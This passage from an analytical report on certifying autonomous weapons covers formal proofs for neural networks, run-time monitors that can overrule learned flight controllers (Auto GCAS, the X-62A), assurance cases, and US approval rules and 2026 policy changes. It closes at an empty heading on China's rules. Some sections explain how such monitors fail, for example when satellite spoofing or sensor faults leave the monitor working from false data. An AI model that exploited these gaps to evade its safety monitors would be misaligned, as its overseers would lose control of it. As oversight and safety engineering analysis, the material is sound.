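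A proof can also hold without ruling out the mistake an army fears most. In another task, α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 properties for a network that finds objects in 52-by-52-pixel images. Each property requires that at least one of the network's boxes still identifies the original object after small changes to the image. The network could meet that requirement for a radar vehicle and still report a bus in the same image as a second radar vehicle.

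Some researchers try to cover larger changes by modelling what the camera might see. In one task, where an aircraft steers along a taxiway by camera, they joined the steering network to a second network that generates the camera images. The second network's inputs are the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings, so the verifier can work with four numbers instead of thousands of pixels. Nine tools answered all 60 questions in the task. But the proofs cover only images that the second network can generate. If it was not trained to generate snow on the taxiway, the proofs do not apply to a snowy day. An enemy will look for conditions like this that the proofs do not cover.

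### Proofs that do not need a definition of the target

Engineers can still prove many properties of a system without defining what counts as a radar vehicle. The HACMS project ruled out whole classes of attack on a helicopter without specifying the helicopter's purpose. Engineers can also fully specify the requirement that a munition stay within its assigned area, because it concerns position and speed.

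For this they need a *closed-loop* proof, which covers the controller together with the motion of the aircraft. They first mark a set of states as safe. For the munition, these would be the combinations of position and velocity that leave it room to turn before it reaches the edge of the box. They then prove that every marked state is inside the box and that the controller's next action from any marked state leads to another marked state. A munition that starts in a marked state can therefore never leave the box, however long it flies. Testing could not establish this because there are too many possible flights to try.

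VNN-COMP includes 12 questions of this kind about control systems with two to six state variables. α,β-CROWN proved six and found counterexamples to the other six. Even for systems this small, the proof depends on a model. For related questions about a quadrotor's stability, the researchers replaced the equations of flight with a small neural network that approximates them. α,β-CROWN answered all 80 questions, 68 of them with proofs, but the proofs apply to a real quadrotor only if the approximation is close enough. An army would still need flight tests to find out how far the aircraft departs from the model. A proof that covers gusts of up to 20 metres a second gives no assurance at 25, though an onboard monitor could detect that the munition had left the conditions covered by the proof.

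The value of a proof that a munition will stay inside a set area depends on what is in that area. In open desert without civilians, the proof would let the authority certify the munition on fairly modest evidence about how well it recognizes vehicles. Over a city, the authority would need stronger evidence, because the munition could mistake a bus for a target without leaving the area.

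## Can run-time limits make an unproven system certifiable?

Proving that a loitering munition will stay inside its permitted area requires verifying the software that steers it, and if that software is a large neural network, the verification may never finish. With run-time assurance, engineers instead verify a much simpler program that can overrule the network in flight. A state can then certify where the weapon flies without knowing what the network will do next, but it cannot certify the weapon's choice of target this way.

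### How the override works

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a system with four parts. The *primary controller*, which may be a person, a conventional program or a neural network, proposes a command. A *monitor* predicts where that command would take the aircraft. A *switching rule* lets the command through if the predicted state is safe, and otherwise substitutes a command from a trusted *backup controller*. The cycle repeats many times a second.

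A state counts as safe only if the backup controller can keep the aircraft within its safety limits from then on. A car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles an hour has not crashed yet, but it cannot brake in time, so its state is outside the safe set. Engineers need a closed-loop proof that the backup will keep the aircraft in the safe set from any starting point in it. The monitor blocks any command from the primary controller that would take the aircraft out of the set, so engineers can use any primary controller without repeating the proof.

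Designers can work out the safe set in advance, or the aircraft can simulate the backup manoeuvre from its predicted state and check that it ends somewhere safe, such as a holding circle. Simulation suits complicated aircraft better, although predictions get less accurate further into the future. It also lets the monitor check each escape path, so the software that generates the paths need not be trustworthy. If a new path fails the check, the aircraft follows the last one that passed.

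Hobbs and colleagues intend the method to supplement, not replace, confidence in the primary controller. A primary controller that keeps triggering the backup would be safe but useless.

### Fifty metres from the fence

Suppose a quadcopter is flying at 20 metres a second towards a geofence, a boundary defined by map coordinates. It can brake at 5 m/s², and its computer and motors take half a second to respond. It covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres before it starts to slow down, and then needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore act at least 50 metres from the fence.

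For a distance *d* from the fence, speed *v*, delay *τ* and braking *a*, the spare distance is

*h* = *d* − *vτ* − *v*²/(2*a*)

The safe set consists of the states in which *h* is zero or more. A simple switch leaves the controller alone until *h* reaches zero and then brakes as hard as it can. A smoother filter limits how fast *h* may fall:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*

Here *γ* is a positive number that the engineers choose. The spare distance may shrink quickly while it is large, but only slowly as it nears zero, and not at all at zero. Therefore *h* never drops below its starting value times e^(−*γt*), which is always positive.

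If *u* is the commanded acceleration towards the fence, then once the delay is allowed for, *h* falls at a rate of *v*(1 + *u*/*a*). The condition therefore limits *u* to at most *a*(*γh*/*v* − 1). With *γ* set to 1 per second, a quadcopter still flying at 20 metres a second faces these limits:

| Distance to fence | Spare distance *h* | What the filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| 90 m | 40 m | Any acceleration up to 5 m/s² |
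| 70 m | 20 m | Holding speed, but no speeding up |
| 60 m | 10 m | Braking at 2.5 m/s² or more |
| 50 m | 0 m | Full braking at 5 m/s² |

The distance needed to stop rises sharply with speed. At 40 metres a second, the quadcopter would need 180 metres. The loitering munition has wings and cannot stop in the air, so its backup has to turn it. At 50 metres a second, with 5 m/s² of sideways acceleration, its turning circle has a radius of 500 metres. If it is heading straight for the edge with the same half-second delay, it must start turning 525 metres away. That is a small loss in a box thirty kilometres wide, but the munition could not turn round in a valley 900 metres across.

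### Learned controllers in a fighter

The US Air Force has used this approach with flight controllers trained by machine learning in the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that belongs to its Test Pilot School. Engineers installed the controllers under DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme. DefenseScoop (2024) reports that the aircraft made 21 test flights for the project between December 2022 and September 2023.

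The X-62A already had a form of run-time assurance. The Air Current describes a system of "safety trips", first proven in the late 1990s, that monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot. The engineers did not change this system when they upgraded the computers. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, called the new controllers "completely unproven robots". He also said every test flight was classed as low risk, meaning no more dangerous than normal flying in an F-16.

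The safety trips did not depend on how the controllers worked, so the engineers could change the controllers quickly. According to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) reports that engineers could swap one set of algorithms for another in minutes, and that pilots sometimes flew tests for two programmes within hours of each other.

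The team began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks against an F-16 with a human pilot. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. Kohler adds that the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights. But the automatic trips are separate from the pilots' switch-off, so the controllers may still have reached some of the limits.

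Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, flew in the aircraft in May 2024. The Cipher Brief quotes him calling the mock dogfight "roughly an even fight" against a pilot with two or three thousand hours. This is one passenger's impression, and he led the service that ran the tests, but it suggests that the limits left the controller enough freedom to fight well.

The low-risk rating applied to test flights with the safety trips working and a pilot on board. It did not certify the learned controllers for combat or for flying without a pilot. Each safety trip ended with a human taking over, but a loitering munition has no pilot, so its backup system would have to fill that role. Kerianne Hobbs, the tutorial's lead author and AFRL's lead for safe autonomy, told Zacharias (2024), in *Agility Matters*, that the project made her realise traditional verification and validation would not help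 the Air Force use this technology quickly. She also warned that other countries might move ahead.

### The F-16's ground-collision system

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which overrules human pilots, has the best service record of any run-time assurance system. It entered service on American F-16s in late 2014. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take in one fixed recovery, rolling its wings level and pulling up at five times the force of gravity, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. If the path comes within a safety margin of the ground, the system carries out the recovery and then returns control to the pilot.

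Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 case in which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9g. His aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

According to Air Combat Command, the laboratory's tests before the system entered service included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. By the same arithmetic as for the munition's test sorties, that supports a failure rate below about one in 560, if the test recoveries were like real emergencies. AFRL counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved by July 2020. *Auto GCAS*, a page from Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, gives a total of 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. These are the developers' own counts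 of successes, and calculating a success rate would also require the number of times the system should have acted and did not. But when a pilot is unconscious and the aircraft is diving, it is hard to credit the recovery to anything else.

Other forces plan to use Auto GCAS. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will begin fitting it to two types of jet, and NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that Israel will put it on its F-16s.

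Adding a monitor to an existing aircraft can take years. Taiwan's air force sought Auto GCAS after a fatal crash in 2018, but its older F-16s had analogue flight controls, so Lockheed Martin had to adapt a system designed for digital ones. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) reports that Taiwan's jets still lacked Auto GCAS when one crashed into the sea in January 2026. The defence minister hoped to finish the installation by the end of 2027.

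### Which limits can a monitor enforce?

Auto GCAS has an easy task in one respect, because the ground stays still and a map shows where it is. A monitor can enforce a requirement only if it can measure whether the weapon is about to break it. Some of the munition's requirements pass this test and others do not:

| Requirement | What the monitor must know | Can it enforce the requirement? |
|---|---|---|
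| Stay inside the box | Position and velocity | Yes, with reliable navigation |
| Search for at most two hours | Time since launch | Yes |
| Stay above 200 metres while searching | Height above the ground | Yes, with a reliable altimeter |
| Make no more than three attacks from one launcher | Number of attacks so far | Yes, if the munitions can share a count |
| Attack only listed vehicles | What the vehicle really is | No |
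| Spare a crew that has surrendered | What the crew has done | No |
| Avoid disproportionate civilian harm | Expected harm and military advantage | No |

The last requirement comes from the laws of war, which forbid an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. A commander has to weigh the two, and no sensor measures either.

Equipment exists for the limits in the upper half of the table. In September 2025 a US Navy team tested a device that ends a missile's flight if the missile strays during a trial. *Building Trust in Autonomous Systems through an Alternative Test Strategy* (Agte, Santos and Marzolf, 2026) reports that the team mounted the device on a crewed NASA aircraft and deliberately flew across the programmed boundaries. The device issued its termination command after the crossings and again when the team simulated a loss of GPS.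 Because the command did not destroy the aircraft, the flight tested the device's logic and signals but not where the wreckage of a real missile would land.

Engineers could try to monitor target recognition with a second neural network, but it might make the same mistakes as the first. A simple rule might work better, such as blocking an attack unless the munition's receiver had detected the right radar signal within the past ten seconds. That would prevent many mistaken attacks on buses, though perhaps not on one parked beside a working radar, and it would not protect a school with a radar on its roof. A cap on the number of attacks is also crude but useful. If a launcher holds twenty munitions but may make only three attacks, it can hit at most three wrong targets, however bad the recognition software is.

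### When the monitor causes trouble

A monitor that acts too readily can ruin a mission. Suppose the munition's monitor runs ten checks a second for two hours, or 72,000 in total. If each check has a one-in-100,000 chance of a false alarm, and the errors are independent, the monitor will needlessly interrupt about 51 per cent of sorties.

The designers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions third among their priorities, behind doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. Engineers concluded from the results that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained for a successful recovery, by which time an alert pilot would already have acted.

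The backup may also be dangerous in combat. Climbing is the right response to nearby ground on a training flight, but an aircraft flying low to hide from radar may climb into view of an enemy missile battery. F-16 pilots can choose a smaller safety margin for low flying, interrupt a recovery or switch the system off. A munition has no pilot to make that choice, so the certifying authority has to settle it before launch. Circling and waiting makes the munition an easy target, while diving into the ground requires someone to know that the ground is empty.

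Limits can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted area. Separate monitors might avoid the ground first and let the aircraft cross the boundary. A single integrated system could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it would cost much more and take longer to build. It would also be harder to verify, losing some of the simplicity that made the monitor attractive.

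The monitor depends on sensors that an enemy can attack. If false satellite signals shift the munition's apparent position by 300 metres, it can fly 300 metres out of its box while the monitor calculates that it is still inside. Battle damage can also make the monitor's model of the aircraft wrong. If a hit reduces the quadcopter's braking from 5 to 4 m/s², it needs 60 metres to stop, and a monitor that still starts braking 50 metres from the fence will let it cross by 10 metres.

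Auto GCAS will not start a recovery when a system it relies on has failed, because a navigation fault could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground. This is sensible, but it means that a sensor failure also removes the protection. After the crash in Taiwan, a former F-16 instructor told NOWnews that people should not be too quick to blame the lack of Auto GCAS, since it could not have acted if the mission computer that feeds it had failed.

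Designers face a harder choice over what a munition should do when its GPS is jammed. An enemy with a jammer can defeat a munition that destroys itself after a long loss of GPS, as the Navy's device is programmed to do, but one that carries on may leave its permitted area. Motion sensors can estimate its position for a while without satellites, but their error grows with time, so they only delay the point at which the munition must destroy itself or risk leaving the area.

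### Joining the evidence in an assurance case

Since a monitor covers some requirements and leaves others open, the certifying authority needs a way to combine it with tests and proofs. An assurance case does this by breaking one large claim into smaller ones and attaching evidence to each. Suppose the army wants to show that, in a particular desert, the munition will attack a civilian vehicle on fewer than one sortie in 10,000. The case might rest on three claims:

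| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The munition stays inside the box | A closed-loop proof, a monitor, and flight tests of the model behind them |
| A civilian vehicle is in its search area on at most 1 sortie in 100 | Surveillance of the desert |
| On such a sortie, it attacks the vehicle at most 1 time in 100 | 300 realistic trials with civilian vehicles and no mistaken attack |

If the munition stays in its box, the other two figures multiply to one in 10,000. The army would need to fly about 30,000 ordinary sorties without a mistaken attack to show the same thing. The 300 trials are enough here because the surveillance and the monitor provide the rest of the evidence.

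The argument also shows what could invalidate it. If refugees start to cross the desert and civilian vehicles appear on half of all sorties, the rate rises to one mistaken attack in 200. The authority could therefore make the certificate conditional on continued surveillance. It might also notice that the navigation software and the monitor take their position from the same satellite receiver, so one jammer could defeat both.

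An assurance case can be persuasive but wrong. The developer usually writes it and wants the system certified. In this example, the surveillance figure is the weakest part, but it affects the product of the multiplication as much as the trial results do. An authority would be wise to pay someone other than the developer to look for claims that fail.

### Widening the certificate in stages

The authority could certify the munition in stages, starting with one empty desert. Meanwhile, the army could fly it over farmland with its warhead removed and record which vehicles it would have attacked. If the record is good enough, the authority adds farmland to the operating conditions, and the army repeats the unarmed flights over the outskirts of a town. The X-62A team similarly tried defensive manoeuvres before attacks.

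Each stage and each new version of the recognition network needs its own evidence. The evidence for the geofence monitor remains valid after such an update, so run-time assurance is especially useful for software that developers update often. The authority must also be prepared to narrow a certificate when the enemy introduces a new decoy, which unarmed peacetime flights would not have encountered.

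Civil aviation regulators have demanded this kind of evidence for longer, but their software standards predate machine learning. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood et al., 2025) cites a review that found the usual methods for safety-critical code insufficient for neural networks. It also cites research concluding that software that detects and corrects faults in flight adds a layer of safety but cannot replace verification or certification.

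The standard most relevant to the munition's geofence is ASTM F3269, which covers run-time assurance in unmanned aircraft. Its first version used the simple switch between a primary and a backup controller, and Hobbs and colleagues write that the second allowed for other kinds of filter. Standards for the learned component have developed more slowly. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE began joint work on machine learning in aircraft in 2019. In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance for systems that assist people or work alongside them, and left more independent systems for later. An army could apply much of this to how its munition flies, but it would have to write its own standard for choosing targets, because civil aircraft don't do that.

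## What must an autonomous weapon pass before the United States fields it?

The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has written part of such a standard for choosing targets in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The directive requires every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to go through verification, validation and realistic testing that give "sufficient confidence" on three points. The weapon must work as expected against an enemy who adapts to it. It must complete its attacks within the area and time its commander intended, or else stop or get further input from an operator. It must also be robust enough to keep failures rare and limit the harm they do.

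None of these requirements has a pass mark. The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and an under secretary oversees the setting of minimum thresholds. An official could not tell from the directive whether the loitering munition's 300 trials among civilian vehicles without a mistaken attack would be enough.

The directive requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to choose every target. The department has a procedure for approving weapons that choose targets themselves. A commander who decides where the munition may search, for how long and for which vehicles might have exercised enough judgment in an empty desert but too little over a city.

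### Which weapons need senior review?

Besides the ordinary approvals, some autonomous weapons need the consent of three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. The directive exempts several classes of weapon from this senior review:

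| Weapon and use | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition that dives on a vehicle the operator picked | No | Semi-autonomous, as long as it has no mode for choosing targets itself |
| Loitering munition that searches while an operator watches | Yes | Supervision exempts only defensive weapons |
| Loitering munition that searches unsupervised | Yes | Autonomous and lethal |
| Supervised ship's gun that shoots down missiles aimed at a crewed ship | No | Defends people aboard against a sudden attack |
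| The same gun in a mode that picks out people | Yes | The defensive exemptions cover only equipment as targets |
| Supervised gun that protects a deployed crewless vessel from drones | No | Defends an uncrewed vessel against equipment |
| Jammer that picks out drones and cuts their radio links | No | Uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |

Exempt weapons still have to meet the testing requirements, and their developers must document why the exemption applies. But whether a weapon is exempt depends partly on how soldiers intend to use it. A homing munition that finds its target after launch counts as semi-autonomous if tactics maximize the chance that only the selected targets are in view when its seeker switches on. An army could therefore keep its munition out of senior review by telling soldiers to launch only at a radar column they have already located. This would restrict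 how soldiers use the munition in practice, and commanders would need specific approval before using it for open searches. It would also make civilians' safety depend on intelligence about the column's location.

In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had yet been required to undergo senior review, according to Breaking Defense (2023). The publication inferred that either no programme had met the criteria or any that did had received a waiver. Human Rights Watch (2023) reports that when asked about reviews at a briefing that January, an official would not comment on individual weapons. Developers may have avoided building weapons that needed review, which would support Dahm's view that certification holds autonomy back, or they may have had no use for such weapons yet.

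### The munition's route to approval

If the army wants the version that searches unsupervised, the three officials examine the design and the army's plans before formal development begins. They check that the munition can stay within a set area and time, that its method of choosing targets accounts for the risk to everything else nearby, and that the army has a test plan and a preliminary legal review. In a smaller programme, formal development begins only after a preliminary design review, so the army may already have flown prototypes.

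*Developmental testing* comes next. Engineers find out whether the munition meets its specification and fix it where it does not. In 2015 a Pentagon working group on autonomy published a plan for research into the methods they would need, the *Technology Investment Strategy 2015–2018*. It set five goals:

1. Requirements precise enough for engineers to test.
2. Designs that produce traceable evidence while engineers are building them.
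3. Test results that accumulate from simulation through to operational testing.
4. Monitors that predict and correct bad behaviour while the system is running.
5. Assurance cases built from parts that already have evidence behind them.

The strategy set out what research managers should fund. Ten years later, the Department of Defense gave test teams practical but non-compulsory advice in its guidebook on developmental testing of autonomous systems. The guidebook recommends breaking a mission and a system into parts, testing them repeatedly as the design changes, and combining the results into an assurance case. It also covers run-time assurance, formal verification, and several techniques that suit the munition.

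Testers can run an autonomous munition's software on a *surrogate platform*, such as a cheap drone without a warhead. In *live, virtual and constructive testing*, they combine real equipment with simulators and computer-generated forces, so one real munition could search a range alongside nineteen simulated ones. *Cognitive instrumentation* records what happens inside the software. If the munition flies past a bus, the recording could show whether the software classified the vehicle as a bus or failed to detect it. In *adversarial testing*, people try to defeat the munition. With *task-based certification*, an authority could approve the munition for finding radar vehicles before approving it for attacking them.

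According to the guidebook, this work is hard because requirements for autonomous behaviour are often too vague to test, or so narrow that they miss what matters. Another difficulty is that when a weapon acts without a human controller, responsibility for safety moves from its user to the people who design and test it.

The army must also approve the munition as safe to handle and fly. The directive requires safety engineering under Military Standard 882E, in which engineers rate each hazard by its severity and likelihood, and only more senior officials can accept the greater risks. Engineers assess software separately because past data are a poor guide to how often a program will fail. They must analyse and test a program more thoroughly if it has more control over a hazard or the hazard is worse, and the requirements are strictest for software that can cause a catastrophe with nobody able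 to intervene.

A weapons safety board might check whether the warhead could go off in storage or during launch. An airworthiness authority would ask whether the airframe and flight controls are safe to fly near other aircraft. Neither approval would show that the munition can tell a radar vehicle from a bus.

In *operational testing*, soldiers like those who will use the munition try it in conditions as close to war as a range allows. Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983 so that someone outside the organisations buying a weapon would judge these tests. The director approves test plans for major programmes and others designated for oversight. A cheap munition might not fall into either group. The directive would still require the army to test it realistically, but the army would judge the results itself.

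Before the department fields an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, lawyers must complete a final review of whether it complies with domestic and international law, particularly the law of war. The department's own rules require this review, although the United States has not joined the protocol that contains Article 36.

The senior officials then review the munition again, this time using results instead of plans. They must confirm that testing assessed how it performs against possible enemy actions, that trained operators can readily understand its controls, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves. The army must also have a way to notice when the munition's surroundings, data or use change enough to make a failure more likely.

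### Updates and waivers

A new version of the munition needs both senior reviews again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. Smaller changes need only enough testing to show that they have not degraded critical safety features. The directive does not define "substantial". Suppose the enemy introduces new decoys every month and the army retrains the recognition network each time. If every new network counts as a substantial change, the reviews will probably take longer than each network remains useful. If none does, after a year the munition will be running software that the reviewing officials never considered.

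The directive also allows the deputy secretary of defense to waive senior review "in cases of urgent military need", at the request of a reviewing official. It sets no expiry date for a waiver. Human Rights Watch noted this provision in its assessment of the 2023 directive and called for more transparency about the reviews.

The waiver covers only the section on senior review and the paragraph that requires the two approvals. The requirements for verification, validation and realistic testing are in a different section, and the armed services' duty to carry out a legal review is in another. An army with a waiver therefore still has to test its munition and have lawyers examine it, but it does not have to show the results to senior officials outside the army, who might find them inadequate.

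### New rules and new offices

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, which CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* identifies as NSPM-11, giving the department 90 days, until 3 September, to revise its policy on autonomous weapons. The department does not appear to have published a revision by early December, so the 2023 directive still seems to be in force. The department could have changed the policy without announcing it, since according to NDTV it did not disclose April's targeting guidance either.

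CSIS, a Washington research institute, wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include the software that combines sensor data and selects targets, as well as the drone that carries out the attack. The current directive covers only weapon systems, so a program that recommends targets to a drone operator might avoid senior review even if the operator accepts nearly all its recommendations. A revised directive with the wider definition could bring more systems under review.

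In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the operational test office's staff cut by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive. He called the functions he was removing redundant and expected to save more than $300 million a year. The office kept its legal duties but had fewer people to examine each test plan and attend each trial.

In June 2026, the Department of War memorandum *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026) gave wide powers to a new office for unmanned systems. The office directs the purchase of small and medium drones, crewless ground vehicles, most crewless vessels, and software for autonomy and swarming, but it does not control existing major programmes. It also sets safety certification standards for the systems it covers, decides when they are ready for mass production and oversees their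 operational testing. The memorandum does not mention the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation.

Putting these powers in one office could improve the evidence. The office can require manufacturers to use common interfaces, which would let testers reuse their tools, and it can halt the fielding of a system that performs badly. But an office that has spent two years and much of its budget on a munition has a reason to judge the munition's tests generously. Its director reports to the deputy secretary, who can also waive senior review. The general counsel still supervises the office's lawyers, which keeps legal advice partly outside the office's control.

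### Delay as a risk

In a memorandum of 28 September 2026, Hegseth changed how the department approves defences against drones. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* that the memorandum required officials to treat delay as an operational risk. According to a department release reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days once lawyers have the information they need. If an authority has not acted on a request within 30 days, the requester notifies the secretary's office.

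Officials may also issue interim approvals when testing indicates that the risk is low or manageable. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that operators can use a system while others finish the longer-term documents. Services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. The department said that the memorandum does not authorise anyone to break the law or compromise safety.

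A corrected version of the counter-drone guidance followed on 5 November. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The new version also removed a line about coordinating a fielding review with a deputy general counsel and routed completed legal reviews through the counter-drone task force's legal adviser.

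The memorandum does not cover the loitering munition, which attacks ground vehicles. Many of the systems it covers would not have needed senior review anyway, because they jam drones or shoot them down under an operator's supervision. The memorandum matters for other autonomous weapons because its reasoning could apply to any system that a commander wants sooner.

That reasoning is partly right. Suppose a base can expect one damaging drone attack every four years, and a jammer would stop half of such attacks. Waiting six months for approval would then allow, on average, one-sixteenth of a damaging attack that the jammer would have stopped. An official who considers only what the jammer might do wrong will refuse approval too often. But base staff can use records of past incidents to estimate the harm from waiting, whereas they need tests to find out how often the jammer will disrupt a passing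 aircraft's navigation. If the official has to decide before those tests are complete, the known harm from delay may outweigh the unmeasured danger to aircraft.

The rules for refusing requests also give officials a reason to approve them. ExecutiveGov reports that every rejected request must be sent to the task force with a signed explanation. If approving a doubtful system requires no comparable justification, an official who refuses one will have more work to do and more superiors to answer to.

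### Testing in exercises and combat

Project Agincourt, which Hegseth announced on 30 September, is preparing a four-star command for autonomous warfare. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that the Pentagon will use realistic exercises and, when possible, combat to test systems and decide which to expand. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that the project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, promised in a letter of 19 October that "evidence will decide outcomes" and that systems would not be "declared ready on paper".

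The new command is due to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) adds that if Congress does not legislate, the project's leaders expect the secretary to delegate whatever authorities he can. A Senate defence bill would create a similar command and give it authority over operational testing, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, so the organisation that wanted the weapons would also test them.

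In combat, unlike on a test range, a real enemy is trying to defeat the weapon, so combat can reveal a new decoy or kind of jamming within days. It is much less useful for finding rare mistakes. Suppose competing munitions each fly 40 sorties. One that destroys 30 targets is probably better than one that destroys 15. But a munition that attacks a civilian vehicle on average once in 100 sorties has a 67 per cent chance of completing its 40 sorties without attacking one. The army also may not find out which vehicle a munition hit in combat.

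The directive defines fielding as making a weapon available for operational use, "rather than testing, exercises, or experiments". Sending a prototype into battle apparently counts as fielding, even if its developers call it a test. The munition that searches by itself would need senior approval, or a waiver, before its first combat trial.

### Is approval faster, or is the evidence weaker?

Some of the changes remove waiting time without affecting what anyone knows about a weapon. Others let soldiers use it before the evidence is complete, or leave fewer independent people to judge the evidence:

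| Change | What it speeds up | Likely effect on the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No repeat safety review for the same system and use | Removes duplicate work | None, if the use really is the same |
| Legal review within about 10 days | Lawyers' work once they have the information | None if the information is complete, but lawyers may feel pressure to stop asking questions |
| Interim approval | First use of a tested system | Less complete at first use |
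| Signed explanation for each refusal | Approval of doubtful systems | Unchanged, but officials may accept less |
| Buyer oversees operational testing | Decisions on production and fielding | Less independent |
| Smaller operational test office | Cuts some outside scrutiny | Less independent |
| Exercises and combat as tests | Choice of systems to expand | More realistic, but some of it comes after fielding |

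The official case for speed predates the counter-drone memorandum. In July 2025 Hegseth told weapons boards to answer requests to arm drones within 30 days, and he let colonels and Navy captains buy and test drones themselves. Fox News' *Hegseth tears up red tape, orders Pentagon to begin drone surge* quotes him as writing that "our major risk is risk-avoidance". Announcing an overhaul of weapons buying that November, he argued that the department would have failed if soldiers died because it took too long to equip them. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Overhaul of DOD Acquisition Systems* reports that scorecards for weapons programmes would focus on delivery time. In his memorandum on unmanned systems, he also wrote that adversaries together produce millions of them each year, while the United States had been slow to field them at scale.

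Delays in approval can kill soldiers, and a slow review is not necessarily a careful one. Nobody learns more about a weapon while the request to approve it sits unread for four months. Another service's approval can also be good evidence when the equipment and its use are the same. The case for faster approval is strongest for small reconnaissance drones, whose failure usually does little harm, and for defences that a base needs now. It is weaker for a munition that selects which vehicles to attack, because the army would field it knowing less about whom it might kill.

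Critics can point out that a scorecard based on days to delivery leaves out mistaken attacks. A programme manager who fields a munition in eight months will look successful immediately, while a fault that appears once in 1,000 sorties may take years to show up. The lack of transparency that concerns Human Rights Watch adds to this problem. When the department keeps review results secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a quick approval came from efficient officials or from a missing test.

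### The Coons–Reed bill

In June 2026, Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed proposed putting a version of the reviews into law. Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), would make it department policy to use autonomy as much as practicable, with continuous and rigorous human oversight. It would sort autonomous weapons into those that pose little or no risk to human life if they fail and those that pose a moderate or high risk.

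Under the bill, the under secretary for research and engineering would review a weapon before prototyping or formal development, and again before fielding, this time in consultation with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The process would need fewer signatures than senior review under the directive and, in some programmes, would begin earlier. Each approval would last three years and cover substantially similar variants. Weapons the department had exempted from earlier reviews would need the new review unless the bill exempted them.

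The bill has no equivalent to the directive's general waiver for urgent military need. The under secretary could temporarily waive only an updated legal review, for a real conflict or a compelling national interest. The draft lets that waiver last "longer than one year", which may be a mistake for "no longer than". The bill's exemption for supervised defence against sudden attacks is also wider than the directive's, because it does not require people to be in the place or vehicle under attack.

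The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, would have to ensure that every covered system works as expected against an adapting enemy, whether or not the office currently oversees its programme. This would address the objection that an army could test its own cheap munition without outside scrutiny. It would also give far more work to an office that Hegseth has cut by half, so the requirement would have little effect unless Congress paid for more testers.

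The senators would allow some weapons to operate without continuous human monitoring. After a review, the secretary would have to find such a weapon safer and more reliable for its intended use than approved alternatives under continuous supervision. He would then notify the congressional defence committees, any of which could block the exemption by objecting within 30 days.

This comparison gives officials a clearer question than whether a risk is acceptable, but answering it could take extensive testing. If the unsupervised munition attacked a wrong target once in 100 sorties and the supervised version twice, the army would need about 2,300 sorties with each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

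## Do other states require less?

An American army that had to fly thousands of trial sorties would fall behind a rival only if the rival flew fewer. Dahm wrote that rivals might be willing to do without certification, which leaves open whether they do. Several states have published rules on testing weapons, but most keep the results secret, so it is much easier to find out what a state requires than how strictly it applies the requirement.

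### China's rules

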